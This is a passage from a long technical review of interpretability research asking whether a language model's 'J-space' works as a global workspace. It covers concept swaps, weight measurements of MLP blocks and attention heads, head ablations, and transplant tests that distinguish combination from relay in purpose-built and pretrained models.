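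| Any damage would have the same effect | Make random or unrelated edits of the same size and measure the same outcome | Yes for some outcomes, including experiential language. *JLence* used one random set on a small model, with mixed results |
| The intermediate concept's vector already contains the answer | Add only the suspected amount of the answer at the same layers, or put one replacement into different steps of a calculation | In part. Claude's arithmetic and the timing of its swaps count against leakage, but Nanda's team couldn't rule it out in Qwen |
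| Any dictionary of directions would do | Repeat the test with other dictionaries, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors | In part. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with random vectors and with two other lenses |
| The structure is present without training | Refit the lens and repeat the measurements on the same architecture with random weights | In part. Rahbar measured the Ignition Index near the start of training, but Gurnee and colleagues' swaps and ablations concern trained models |

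## Whether many parts of the model read the same representation

Most of the swaps so far changed one concept and checked one answer. They show that Claude uses concepts in its J-space, but broadcast requires many components to read the same representation. In the Spanish passage, a single swap to French changed both the author and the currency that Claude named, which hints at broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues look for it more systematically by repeating one swap under many questions and by measuring which directions the model's weights respond to.

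### One swap under sixteen functions

The behavioural test treats each prompt as a function and the concept in it as the argument. "The capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of" are three functions applied to France. The researchers replace the J-lens vector for France with the one for China at every token position, across a band of middle layers, and make the same edit for every prompt. If several parts of the model read this vector, the answers should change to China's capital, language and continent, and in this example they did.

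The full experiment used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four functions for each category. Four arguments give twelve ordered pairs to swap, so the sixteen functions give 192 trials. A trial succeeded only if the right answer for the new argument became the model's first choice:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, mostly months |
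| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

Each vector met only the four functions of its own category, so the experiment never tests whether sixteen functions can read one representation.

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original argument, and the answer for the new one often appeared further down its ranking. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the number of successful swaps to 101, but it also pushed the coordinates past the values being exchanged. If "France" has a coordinate of 2 and "China" has 0.5, an ordinary swap leaves them at 0.5 and 2, while a doubled one leaves them at −1 and 3.5, making "China" more active than "France" was before the edit. The additional successes show that the vector can drive these answers, but they are weaker evidence of how the model uses it at ordinary strengths.

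Swaps worked best for concepts that were already active. Gurnee and colleagues measure how active a concept is with workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector in an undisturbed run. They average it over two positions, that of the argument and the one where they read the answer. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

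Part of this relationship follows from how a swap works, because swapping two barely active concepts changes almost nothing. Using edits of the same size in every category would make the comparison fairer.

### Why numbers fail

The paper offers two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small integers outside the workspace, or its representations of these integers may not align with the J-lens vectors for the number tokens.

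The earlier arithmetic swaps give some support to the first explanation. They worked for intermediate results the model had computed, but had almost no effect for the 4 and the 17, which were in the prompt. The number words in the sixteen-function test were also in the prompt, so the model may have processed them outside the J-space too.

The second explanation remains possible because the model might convert "four" into a representation closer to the digit 4, which a swap of number words would miss. Researchers could test this by building a probe for each number without the J-lens, as they did for two-hop questions, and swapping the whole probe. If that changed the answers under all four functions, the model would have a shared representation that the J-lens vector doesn't capture.

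### What the successes leave open

Nanda's objection about two-hop questions also applies to the results for countries. If the direction for a capital partly consists of the direction for its country, swapping France for China could turn Paris into Beijing without any component looking up China's capital. The same could apply to languages. Countries gave the best results, but this explanation is also especially plausible for them. The arithmetic swaps are evidence against it as a general account of Claude's reasoning, but they don't rule it out for these country facts.

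Even if the model does look up each answer, the test does not show how many components read the vector. Suppose the model has one general mechanism for recalling facts, which takes an entity and the type of fact required. It would use this mechanism to answer questions about France's capital, language and continent. It would give the same answers if three separate circuits each read "France". We have to examine the components to distinguish these cases.

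### How strongly MLP blocks respond

Gurnee and colleagues begin with the MLP blocks. They take a direction $v$ of length one at layer $\ell$, pass it through the next layer's MLP block on its own, and measure the length of the output. The MLP gain compares this length with the median for random directions $u$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\operatorname{median}_u \|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\|}$$

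The gain of J-lens vectors is near 1 before the workspace band, rises to roughly 10 inside it, and falls again in the last layers. For comparison, the gain of the directions that individual MLP neurons write to in the preceding layer stays near 1 throughout.

Later layers have equal access to everything in the residual stream, but they respond more strongly to some of it than to the rest. Within the band, an MLP block responds about ten times as strongly to a typical J-lens vector as to a typical neuron's output. This difference is the best answer to the objection that a transformer broadcasts everything.

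However, a high gain does not show that many neurons respond. If one neuron contributes an output of length 10, the total length is 10. If a hundred neurons each contribute an output of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the total length is also 10. The gain is the same in both cases, but only the second resembles a broadcast.

Butlin and colleagues raise another difficulty. The J-lens should pick out vectors that can have large effects inside the model, so it is unsurprising if those vectors are unusually influential, and each might exert its influence in a different way. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the lens does favour directions with large effects, and amplification by the next MLP block is one way such effects can arise.

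### Sorting features by their alignment with the J-space

A second set of directions partly avoids this problem. The researchers took features from sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without using the J-lens, and sorted them by lens kurtosis, which measures how sharply a feature points to a few tokens. They then drew 2,000 features from each of six groups, ranging from the top 1% and the next 4% down to the bottom half. Features in the top 1% had the highest gain, while the gain of those in the bottom half stayed close to that of random directions.

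Sorting by kurtosis still uses the J-lens, but it selects for large effects less directly. Doubling all of a feature's token scores leaves its kurtosis unchanged, so a feature cannot enter the top stratum just by having a large effect. Size can still affect the selection, because if the lens barely responds to a feature, that feature's scores may be mostly noise.

In the early part of the band, the top stratum of features had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the model's real workspace directions, because they don't have to correspond to single tokens. If so, the gain of the J-lens vectors understates how strongly the model amplifies its workspace.

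The same strata allow a better measurement of breadth. For every MLP neuron, the researchers found the feature most closely aligned with its input weights, which determine what the neuron responds to, and recorded that feature's stratum. The six strata contain equal numbers of features, so each would receive about 17% of the matches if matches were random. At the peak, in the early part of the band, 42% of neurons had their best match in the top stratum and 6% in the bottom one.

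The researchers got a similar result without the autoencoder. They looked for each neuron's best match in a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The best match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the band and 60–65% inside it.

These figures are better evidence of broadcast than the gain because they count neurons, but they only count how many prefer the J-space as a whole. A thousand neurons that each read a different concept would give the same percentage as a thousand that all read "France". To measure broadcast of a single concept, we'd need to count the neurons that read each direction.

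Another measurement comes closer to this. For each direction, the researchers take the neurons whose alignment with it exceeds a threshold that random directions pass only 0.1% of the time, and add up their squared cosines. They then divide this total, called the tail energy, by the same total for random directions. The ratio rises steadily from the lowest stratum to the highest, and J-lens vectors also score well above the random baseline. Tail energy still combines the number of connections with their strength, so it would help to report separately how many neurons exceed the threshold.

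Alignment with neurons' input weights peaks early in the band, while alignment with their output weights peaks late. The paper interprets this as many components reading from the workspace as soon as it forms, with writing most common when the model is preparing its output. This pattern fits a broadcast less well than it might seem to, because few layers remain to read what neurons write late in the band. Some of the late writing is probably preparation for the next token.

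### Attention heads that copy concepts between positions

Only attention heads can carry a concept to other positions. A head's query and key weights determine which positions it attends to. The product of its value and output weights, the matrix $W_{OV}$, turns what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another.

Gurnee and colleagues score each head on two measures. Head gain is the average length of $W_{OV}v$ over a set of directions, divided by the same average for random directions. Label preservation measures whether each concept arrives as itself. Take two concepts with the vectors $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0)$ and $v_{\text{ant}} = (0, 1)$, and two heads with the matrices

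$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both heads triple the length of each vector. $W_1$ copies "spider" as "spider", but $W_2$ swaps "spider" and "ant". To detect this difference, the researchers compare the head's output for each concept with every vector in the set and note the rank of the correct one. They average the reciprocals of these ranks, which gives 1 for $W_1$ and 0.5 for $W_2$. They then compare this average with the head's score on random directions, so that a head that copies everything scores zero.

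The researchers rank all the heads in the workspace band on both measures and score each head by the worse of its two ranks. The best 1% are the broadcast heads. With so many heads, some will score well on any set of directions by chance, so the researchers repeat the selection for several other sets, giving each its own best 1%.

The most useful of these comparisons is a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The researchers applied one random rotation to the whole set, which preserves the angles between the vectors but changes where they point relative to the model's weights. If heads copied J-lens vectors well only because the vectors lie close together, the heads selected for the rotated copy should score equally well. Instead, the heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for the rotated copy or for the directions that MLP neurons write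 to. Among autoencoder features, the stratum with the highest kurtosis again had the highest scores.

The rotation does not rule out the possibility that the heads favour the J-lens vectors because of the region of the residual stream where those vectors lie. A trained model uses some regions far more than others, and a random rotation could move the vectors from a heavily used region to a rarely used one. The features with lower kurtosis partly control for this, since they also come from activations that the model produces.

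Butlin and colleagues agree that the broadcast heads are the right kind of evidence for a shared mechanism, but they find this evidence inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head could have a label preservation of about 0.5 because the correct concept always ranks second, or because the head copies half the concepts perfectly and scrambles the rest. In the second case, different heads might copy different parts of the J-space. They would be more convinced by heads that accurately copy most of the J-space.

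The broadcast heads are concentrated in the first half of the band. The J-lens vectors span fewer effective dimensions there, so a single head can carry a larger share of them.

### Composition scores

The composition score, which showed a change in the model's wiring at the start of the workspace band, covers all the heads rather than a selected subset. It is the variance in how strongly different heads in the next layer would respond to a direction, scaled so that random directions score 1. Directions aligned with the J-space score far above 1 for value weights and for the output weights of heads in the previous layer, but only somewhat above 1 for query and key weights. Attention therefore seems to move J-space content between positions more than it uses that content to determine which positions to attend to.

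The composition score measures how much the strength of the response to a direction varies across heads, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how many heads respond. If four heads have responses of length 4, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is 3. If all four responses have a length of 4, the variance is zero, even though every head reads the direction strongly. A high score therefore shows that some heads specialise in J-space content, not that most heads read it. Such specialisation is still compatible with broadcast, because a few heads could carry a concept to many positions, where MLP blocks then use it.

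### Removing the broadcast heads

So far, the evidence about heads comes from weights alone. To test whether the broadcast heads matter when the model runs, the researchers set these heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to five random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in the same layers.

| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
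|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

Removing the broadcast heads changed the contents of the J-space much more than it changed the next token. But even at the most affected layers, about 17 of the top 25 tokens remained, compared with 21 or 22 in the control. Most of what is in the J-space at a given position therefore does not depend on these heads. The model may compute it at that position or bring it there through other heads.

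The injected-thought result is more striking. The model must carry the concept from the user's message to its reply, and without the broadcast heads it mostly fails to do so. The researchers had selected these heads for copying J-lens vectors, so we should expect this failure if the weight measurements are right. This is a successful prediction of behaviour from weights, which none of the other measurements provides.

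A stricter control than removing random heads would be to remove the heads that best copy some other set of directions. Random heads may do very little, whereas the broadcast heads are strong copiers by definition, so this would test whether losing any strong copiers has the same effect. Repeating the sixteen-function test without the broadcast heads would also be useful, because naming an injected country's capital requires some component to use the injected word, whereas reporting the word requires only that it arrives.

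### What weights and behaviour can each show

Weights show which components could respond to a direction. They are the same for every input, and measuring them requires no edit that might push the model into an unnatural state. But they don't show which components respond in practice. MLP gain measures the response to one direction in isolation, while a real activation contains many other concepts that could suppress the same neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues call it a first-pass approximation. Similarly, $W_{OV}$ determines what a head copies from a position, but the head may rarely attend to positions where the concept is active.

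Behavioural tests have the opposite limitation, since a successful swap shows that the concept affected an answer but not how many components read it.

A more direct test would combine the two by replacing France with China in the input to one attention head or MLP block at a time and recording which answers change. If the capital, language and continent questions depended on different components that all read the same vector, this would be direct evidence of broadcast. If all three depended on the same few components, one general mechanism for recalling facts would explain the country results equally well.

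Independent evidence would also help. The results that Nanda's team reports for Qwen 3.6 27B don't include the sixteen-function test or the weight measurements.

### No separate modules to receive the broadcast

Even showing directly that many parts of the model read the same representation would not establish whether the broadcast is global. "Global" has a clear meaning in global workspace theory, where the workspace sends its contents to every module.

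Butlin and colleagues point out that this meaning becomes unclear in a language model, which may consist of many overlapping circuits, some simple and some sophisticated. In the standard theory, a computation that does not use the workspace directly still takes place inside a module that receives the workspace's contents. In a model without modules, many circuits could have no connection to the workspace, either directly or through a larger component. It would also be less clear that the workspace coordinates the rest of the system.

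Gurnee and colleagues concede that they have no evidence of separate modules. They make a functional claim that one representation is available to many later computations, whether or not those computations belong to well-defined modules. Butlin and colleagues don't object to this use of the term "workspace".

This seems to justify the word "broadcast" fairly well, but "global" less well. A figure such as 42% of neurons is a share of individual components, so it could be high even if whole groups of neurons never read the J-space. Researchers could look for such groups by taking circuits they already understand, such as the one that tracks line width, and measuring how much of each responds to J-lens vectors.

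Dehaene and Naccache point out another anatomical difference. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long axons, whereas J-space directions share units with everything else in the residual stream. The broadcast heads are perhaps the closest counterpart to these neurons, since they are identifiable components that carry content over long distances. Dehaene and Naccache consider the difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to what machines can achieve.

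### A broadcast that reaches only later layers

They regard the transformer's lack of recurrence as a key difference from the brain, where feedback loops sustain a broadcast. In a transformer, a concept that enters the J-space at L70 can reach only components in later layers, not the early layers that interpreted the input. Attention doesn't change this, because a head at L50 can retrieve only what earlier positions contained before L50.

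Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes. Successive layers perform serial steps, and the model reads back each token it writes, which forms a loop while it produces text.

Unrolling a recurrent network that runs for ten steps gives a feedforward network with ten layers that all have the same weights. A transformer's layers can have different weights, so within a fixed number of steps it can do everything the recurrent network can, and more. For longer computations, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. It can repeat this loop indefinitely, but one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers.

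The argument shows what a transformer could compute, not what training has made Claude do. A recurrent system can use the same fact-recall mechanism twice, first to find a country and then to find its capital. If a transformer identifies the country only after its fact-recall layers, it needs another copy of the mechanism in later layers to find the capital. Researchers could study this difference in looped models such as Ouro-2.6B, where a concept from the first pass can reach all the same components on the second. They could test whether those components use it.

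### Workspace or working memory

izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, combines these objections. On this view, a global workspace needs parallel units that compete to submit information, a centre that selects one item at a time, and a broadcast back to the units. Since a standard transformer cannot send information back within a forward pass, the blog post concludes that the J-space is a working memory, which holds information while the model processes it.

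izaktait's point about recurrence is correct, but the comment wrongly treats the J-space as a name for all the spaces between layers, which describes the residual stream. The J-space is a small part of what the residual stream contains, and the weight measurements show that components respond to that part differently.

Nanda also prefers "working memory" and declines to judge the comparison with a global workspace. A working memory in the ordinary sense needs only one reader, but Nanda uses the term for variables that many circuits can write and read. That includes most of what Gurnee and colleagues mean by broadcast, so his disagreement with them is mostly about terminology.

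The term "working memory" also has a drawback, because a working memory has to retain things, and unrelated words soon dropped out of the J-space as Claude read through a list. According to the authors, the model remembers mostly through attention, and the J-space contains what the model is using at the moment.

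## Telling combination from relay in models built with a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues had to find a candidate workspace before they could test it. Other researchers build one into a network, so they know in advance which modules write to it and which read from it. These designed workspaces are good for checking a test before applying it to the J-space.

### Workspaces by design

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposed a network with two internal states. The large state $h_t$ summarises what the system has observed so far. The small state $c_t$ contains only a few elements, which an attention mechanism picks out of $h_t$ in light of the previous small state:

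$$c_t = C(h_t,\ c_{t-1},\ z_t)$$

The random noise $z_t$ varies the choice. Training would favour small states that support useful actions or predictions, such as whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table. Bengio expected that a fairly simple transformation could turn such a state into a sentence, although the state would usually contain more information than the sentence. The paper contains no experiments.

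*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) trained networks whose modules share a few memory slots. At each step, the modules compete to write to the slots, and then every module reads them. In one version, only five modules can write at a time. Limiting capacity sometimes helped a lot. In a task that involved predicting the paths of bouncing balls, a score for how cleanly the network kept the balls apart was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.92 with five slots and 0.35 with ten. But on a video task that involved tracking a hidden object, the best workspace version scored 71.3%, barely above an ordinary transformer's 70.8%.

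A later design, described in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), uses a trained router to send information between modules and do addition in steps. The simplest version, with hand-designed modules, solved every test problem. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* also lists a Global Key-Value Workspace that researchers built into pretrained language models in 2026. Good performance shows that a workspace is useful, but not what the modules send through it.

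### Two ways to reach the same answer

Suppose one module, the source, records who holds each object, and another, the receiver, records where each person is. The network answers "Where is the football?" correctly, but fails if we cut the channel between the modules. As Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, two opposite computations fit these facts. In combination, which they call recombination, the source sends the holder's name and the receiver looks that person up in its own records. In relay, the message already contains the location, and the receiver only forwards it.

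Global workspace theory requires combination, because the specialised processors are supposed to use what they receive. Accuracy can't distinguish combination from relay, and neither can ablating the channel, because both computations fail without it.

He and Wu developed their test on AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters. One of its four modules reads only records such as "The holder of football is Jeff", another reads only records such as "Jeff is in the room", and the other two have no records. The model computes each token in four rounds. In every round, each module writes a packet, a vector of 640 numbers, and the workspace sends a weighted mixture of the packets to all the modules for the next round. A learned competition sets the weights. The workspace has no direct connection to the output, so a packet can affect the answer only by changing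 what a module that receives it does. Training specifies the final answers but not what the modules should send.

When He and Wu set every broadcast to zero, accuracy in their four main models fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need both kinds of record, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one. AFGW therefore depends on its workspace, but this result does not show which computation the workspace performs.

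### One transplant

The main test takes a packet from one run of the model, the donor, and puts it into another, the recipient. The question is "Where is the football?" in both runs, but the facts differ:

| Run | Who holds the football (source's records) | Where people are (receiver's records) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jeff | Jeff in the room, Bill in the hospital | Room |
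| Donor | Bill | Bill in the kitchen | Kitchen |

He and Wu first run the model on the donor's facts and record the packet that the source writes in the third round, while the model computes the first token of its answer. They then run the model on the recipient's facts and replace the source's packet in the same round. This is the last packet that can influence the receiver's final look-up. The rest of the computation continues without interference, and the answer shows what the receiver did:

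- If it ignored the new packet, the answer is still "room".
- If the packet contained the donor's finished answer and the receiver relayed it, the answer is "kitchen".
- If the packet contained Bill's name and the receiver looked him up in its own records, the answer is "hospital".

"Hospital" is the wrong answer in both original runs, so the model can't produce it by copying either one.

An ordinary patching experiment would not distinguish relay from combination. The donor would typically differ from the recipient only in who holds the football, so Bill would be in the hospital in both runs, and both accounts would predict "hospital".

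Across 2,048 cases in the four main models, the answer that combination predicts appeared 97.2% of the time with the transplant and 0.4% of the time without it. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases.

### Controls and the decision rule

He and Wu chose cases by their facts alone, so that the three predicted answers always differed, and kept the cases that the model got wrong without any intervention. None of the 2,048 outputs changed when they replaced a packet with itself or when they transplanted the packet from the last round, which no module reads.

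Another control used a donor with the same facts in a different order. This should have changed no outputs, but in four earlier AFGW models with less training, it changed 13 to 32 of 128. He and Wu traced the problem to the way AFGW reads its records, which favours the last match. In a version without this bias, reordering the records had no effect and the transplant still worked.

The decision rule also has to allow for mistakes in the donor run. If the model wrongly answers "garden" there, a relayed answer would be "garden" too, so He and Wu compare the transplanted run with the donor's actual output. They count only cases where the transplant changes the answer and the donor's output differs from both the recipient's original answer and the answer that combination predicts. The verdict is relay if the new answer matches the donor's output in most of these cases, and combination if it matches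 the combination prediction in most of them. In the main models, 1,994 cases qualified. The new answer matched the donor's output in 12 of them and the combination prediction in 1,969.

The test was checked on four small networks trained for this purpose. Their designs fixed in advance whether they performed relay or combination, with two networks of each kind. The transplant gave the expected answer in all 4,096 cases.

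They also examined how the packet affects the receiver, which finds a record by computing a query and matching it against what it has stored. When they left the transplanted packet in place but restored the receiver's original query, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they removed the packet but installed the query it had produced, they got the transplant's answer, again in 2,047 cases. The packet therefore works by changing which record the receiver looks up. They also used a donor in which a third person, Cara, had the football. Installing the resulting query produced Cara's location from the recipient's records in 572 of 586 cases, which a merely disrupted query would not do.

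Another version of AFGW has three receivers, with records of people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one packet made all three give the combination answer in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant. This is clearer evidence of broadcast than the sixteen-function test on Claude, because the architecture guarantees that the three receivers are separate.

### Three outcomes

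AFGW's design favours combination because the source can't read the receiver's records. He and Wu therefore trained models in which the source reads both kinds of record and could work out the answer alone. These models still combined, but the same architecture learned to relay when they changed only the training data. For this comparison, they trained two models from the same starting point. In one model's training data, they randomly changed the receiver's location records on every question that needed both kinds of record, so only the source could find the answer. Both models had correct records at test time.

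The table compares these two models with AFGW and with a single-reader model, in which one module reads all the records:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without the broadcast | Result of the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reader | 100% | 98% | No change in any case |
| Trained with unreliable receiver records | 99.8% | 9% | Relay in 99.8% of cases |
| Same architecture, reliable records | 100% | 24% | Combination in 100% |
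| AFGW, four main models | 98% | 24% | Combination in 97% |

An ordinary patch made both models in the matched pair give the donor's answer every time, so it could not distinguish them. He and Wu confirmed the difference by changing the location records at test time. The relay model's answer followed the source's copy of the records in 1,168 of 1,171 trials, while the other model's followed the receiver's records in all 1,171.

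Four more models were trained with unreliable receiver records on only a quarter of these questions, and all four still learned mainly to relay. This makes sense because the source's answer was always right, while combination sometimes failed. We therefore can't tell from a workspace diagram which part of the model does the computing, even if the diagram shows every connection correctly.

The single-reader model has a competitive workspace that broadcasts to every module, but the module with the records can answer questions by itself. He and Wu call the broadcast "nearly unused", though this applies only to what the modules receive. The output stage also reads the workspace directly, and when that connection was blocked, the model got 405 fewer of 2,048 answers right. It used its workspace partly as an output buffer, which is not the function global workspace theory describes. The model also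 had a different task, so its behaviour can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

Ablation can also make a workspace look unimportant when the model does use it. In two models, He and Wu added a second route between the modules and switched the workspace off during half of the training examples. When it was switched off at test time, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But transplanting a packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones that combination predicts, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. There may also be alternative routes around the J-space.

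### Transplants in pretrained models

He and Wu also ran the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, using a message they could identify in advance. The model first answers a question about who owns something by writing a name. The next user turn lists names and locker codes and asks for the code of the person just named. The researchers replaced the activation at the name with one from a run where the model had written another name. The model then gave the new person's code, taken from the list in the run that received the activation, in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12.

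They next edited the attention pattern the model uses to read the list. Restoring the original pattern brought back the original answer, and installing the transplant's pattern reproduced the new one. Both edits worked in 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant had changed the answer, compared with 2 of 72 for random patterns of matched size.

This result shows that the method works on a pretrained transformer, but it doesn't test relay. The name comes before the list, and attention can't reach later tokens, so the transplanted activation could not have contained the donor's code. The message was also an easier case than an unstated concept in the J-space would be, because it was a written word and the researchers replaced its activation at an early layer, where it probably still mostly represents that word.

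Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, come closer to that case. They tested twelve open models, including ordinary transformers and hybrids that replace most attention layers with recurrent ones. In their example, the donor prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and asks where the ball is. The recipient prompt asks about a pen and places Alice in the garden. The researchers copy the activation at the donor's last token into the same layer of the recipient. The recipient should then favour "office" if the activation contains the finished answer, and "garden" if it contains only the intermediate concept, Alice.

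The result depends on the layer. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with 52 layers, the activation increasingly favoured "garden" up to the last attention layer. After that, the effect disappeared and the activation favoured "office" instead. A similar shift occurred in every model, although some of the effect of "Alice" remained where more attention layers followed. A probe could still read "Alice" after the shift, so decoding alone would have given the wrong impression of what the model could still use.

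The activation also carried a pointer to the position of the donor's fact in the list, which favoured the location at that position in the recipient's list. Kale and colleagues could detect this because they had designed the experiment so that the pointer predicted its own answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) had earlier separated several ways of retrieving a fact, but one of them predicted the donor's answer, as relay does, so that experiment could not distinguish the two.

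### What the J-space test would need

To run this protocol on the J-space, researchers would first need questions for which relay and combination predict different answers. The two-hop swaps on Claude don't qualify, because the number of legs on an ant is stored in the model's weights, which are the same in both runs. A transplant from a question about ants should therefore give "six" whether it contains the finished answer or only the concept of an ant. Invented facts in the prompt, such as Bill's location, can differ between runs. A J-lens vector also can't already contain Bill's location, because it is an average over texts unrelated to the story.

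Researchers would also have to define the message. A packet in AFGW is everything a module sends in one round. The J-space component is only part of an activation, and its content depends on how many J-lens vectors they allow. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes the J-space from the internal space the model actually uses, which the J-space may only approximate. A failed transplant could therefore mean that the lens had missed part of the message. Transplanting the J-space component, the remainder and the whole activation separately would help show whether it had.

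The layer and token position also need to be fixed. Results from Kale and colleagues suggest that the same position could pass the test for combination at one layer and show relay a few layers later. So a late transplant that produced relay would not show that the J-space only carries finished answers.

Choosing the sender and receiver is harder, because a transformer has no separate modules. Researchers would have to select groups of attention heads and MLP blocks, such as one that identifies the football's holder and another that finds the holder's location, and show that the groups do different work. In AFGW, each module can read only its own records, but any attention head in a transformer can potentially read the whole prompt. To repeat the query tests, researchers would have to identify the attention patterns or other inputs through which the receiving group retrieves its fact.

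Components that read widely and components that write widely don't necessarily form one channel. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) shows this with a simulated network of 64 nodes that contains a known four-node workspace. Kanai built a decoy from two nodes that receive signals well and two that send them well, with almost no route between the pairs. On a measure of access to the rest of the network, the decoy scored 4.1 and the real workspace 3.1. On a measure that counts only signals passing through the candidate, the decoy scored 0.25 and the workspace 3.24. To use this second measure, researchers have to specify the candidate's size, the surrounding modules and the time over which signals can travel. The weight measurements on Claude don't rule out a similar problem, because components could write some concepts to the J-space and read mostly others.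 To rule it out, researchers would have to follow the same concept from the components that write it to the components that use it.

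## Why training might produce a workspace, and which models have one

He and Wu designed AFGW around a workspace, but nobody designed one into Claude. If the J-space is a workspace, ordinary training produced it, even though pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. One possible explanation is that a shared format would make prediction easier. A sceptic could argue that any model trained this way would appear to have a J-space, with or without a workspace. Results from other models are relevant to both arguments, but researchers have run only a few of the tests on most of those models.

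### What a shared format would save

Suppose a model has 20 circuits that each recognise from different clues that a text is about France, and 30 circuits that use this fact, for example to recall the capital or to predict a French surname. If each of the 20 circuits represented France in its own way, and each of the 30 had to use all 20 representations, the model would need up to 20 × 30 = 600 conversions. With a common format, it would need only 20 + 30 = 50, because each of the 20 circuits would convert its result into that format and each of the 30 would convert out of it.

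In a transformer, the common format would be a single direction in the residual stream. A translation would be weights that make one reading circuit respond to the direction that one writing circuit uses. Private formats would therefore use up weights and crowd the residual stream, because France alone would occupy 20 directions, each of which could interfere with other concepts.

The benefit during training may matter more. A reading circuit can learn a source's private format only from texts that require both the source and that circuit, and some of the 600 combinations will be rare or absent. With a common format, a circuit that has learned to use "France" from one source can also use it from the other 19. The model could then combine facts and operations that never occurred together in training, which flexible generalisation requires.

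Gurnee and colleagues give a short version of this argument, which is that a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once and read it in many places. Before seeing the paper, Nanda already suspected that models had shared directions, which he compares to the clear interfaces between modules in good code.

How much a model saves depends on how many pairs of circuits communicate. If each of the 20 writing circuits served only two reading circuits, 40 private translations would be enough, fewer than the 50 conversions. This is why Nanda expects private directions for results with a single use, and Claude's handling of line width fits that expectation well.

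Economy, though, explains only part of what we mean by a workspace. It explains why a model would have a single direction for each concept, such as France or irony, but not why those directions would belong to a common system or why the model would hold only a few concepts at once. The mere "privileged set" that Butlin and colleagues describe would be just as economical.

A useful structure may have arisen for a reason other than its usefulness. Dehaene and Naccache write that the division between workspace and automatic processing appears with training "precisely because it is functionally useful for flexible planning". Butlin and colleagues say more cautiously that models presumably benefit from this kind of access, or that it comes along with other abilities that help. To decide between these explanations, researchers could train matched models on data that differ in how often one concept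 has to serve several purposes. He and Wu's matched pair of models learned to relay or to combine depending on the training data, which suggests that such experiments are feasible in small networks.

### Why the format might resemble words

According to the economy argument, circuits need to use the same direction for France, but any direction would work. The argument doesn't explain why the shared direction should be related to the word "France".

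Nanda treats this as a coordination problem. Only a few of the relevant circuits are active on any one prompt, so each training update may push them towards a somewhat arbitrary direction. If these pushes even slightly favour the direction of the output token, that bias accumulates over many prompts while the arbitrary parts cancel out.

Even a weak bias towards a word's output direction can largely determine where the agreed direction ends up after many updates. Suppose each update moves the agreed direction by one unit at random and by 0.05 units towards the word's output direction. After 10,000 updates, the movement towards the word adds up to 500 units, while the random movements add up to only about 100, the square root of 10,000. The result therefore points close to the word's direction. These numbers are invented, and real updates are not independent of one another.

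Gurnee and colleagues offer two reasons for such a bias. The first is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so whatever it computes must eventually affect its choice of words. A format close to the vocabulary needs little further conversion, and the model can directly report whatever is stored in that format. The second is that a language model's input and output are both tokens, whereas the brain has to translate between sensory and motor signals, which have very different formats.

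Neither reason implies that every concept has its own token. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, but a model that calculates with twenty-two probably has a direction for that number. He considers the vocabulary a useful approximation of the model's concepts.

The two reasons lead to different expectations about images. If outputs shape the workspace's format, a model that only reads images should still have a mainly verbal workspace. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual component. If inputs matter too, reading images might be enough to produce one. When Claude sees a picture of a face, the J-lens shows that it has recognised one, but the J-lens can return only words, so it can't show whether the workspace also contains something visual. A proper test would need a lens whose targets are pieces of the generated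 image, followed by swaps that change, say, an object's position in the picture.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that the J-spaces of separate language, vision and video models approximately match after a rotation. The directions differ between models, but the distances and angles among concepts are similar. This suggests that the geometry of the J-space partly reflects how concepts are related in the world, and is not just a product of language. Because the comparison is between separate models, it doesn't show whether a model that produces both text and images would use one workspace for both.

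### The deflationary argument

The sceptical argument is that any competent autoregressive model should learn to align its activations with its future output. During training, an error at one token sends gradients back through the attention heads to the earlier positions that the prediction used, which rewards the model for storing information before it is needed. That information is useful only if it eventually makes the right words more likely. The J-lens tests for this alignment between activations and future output, so finding it would not be evidence of a workspace.

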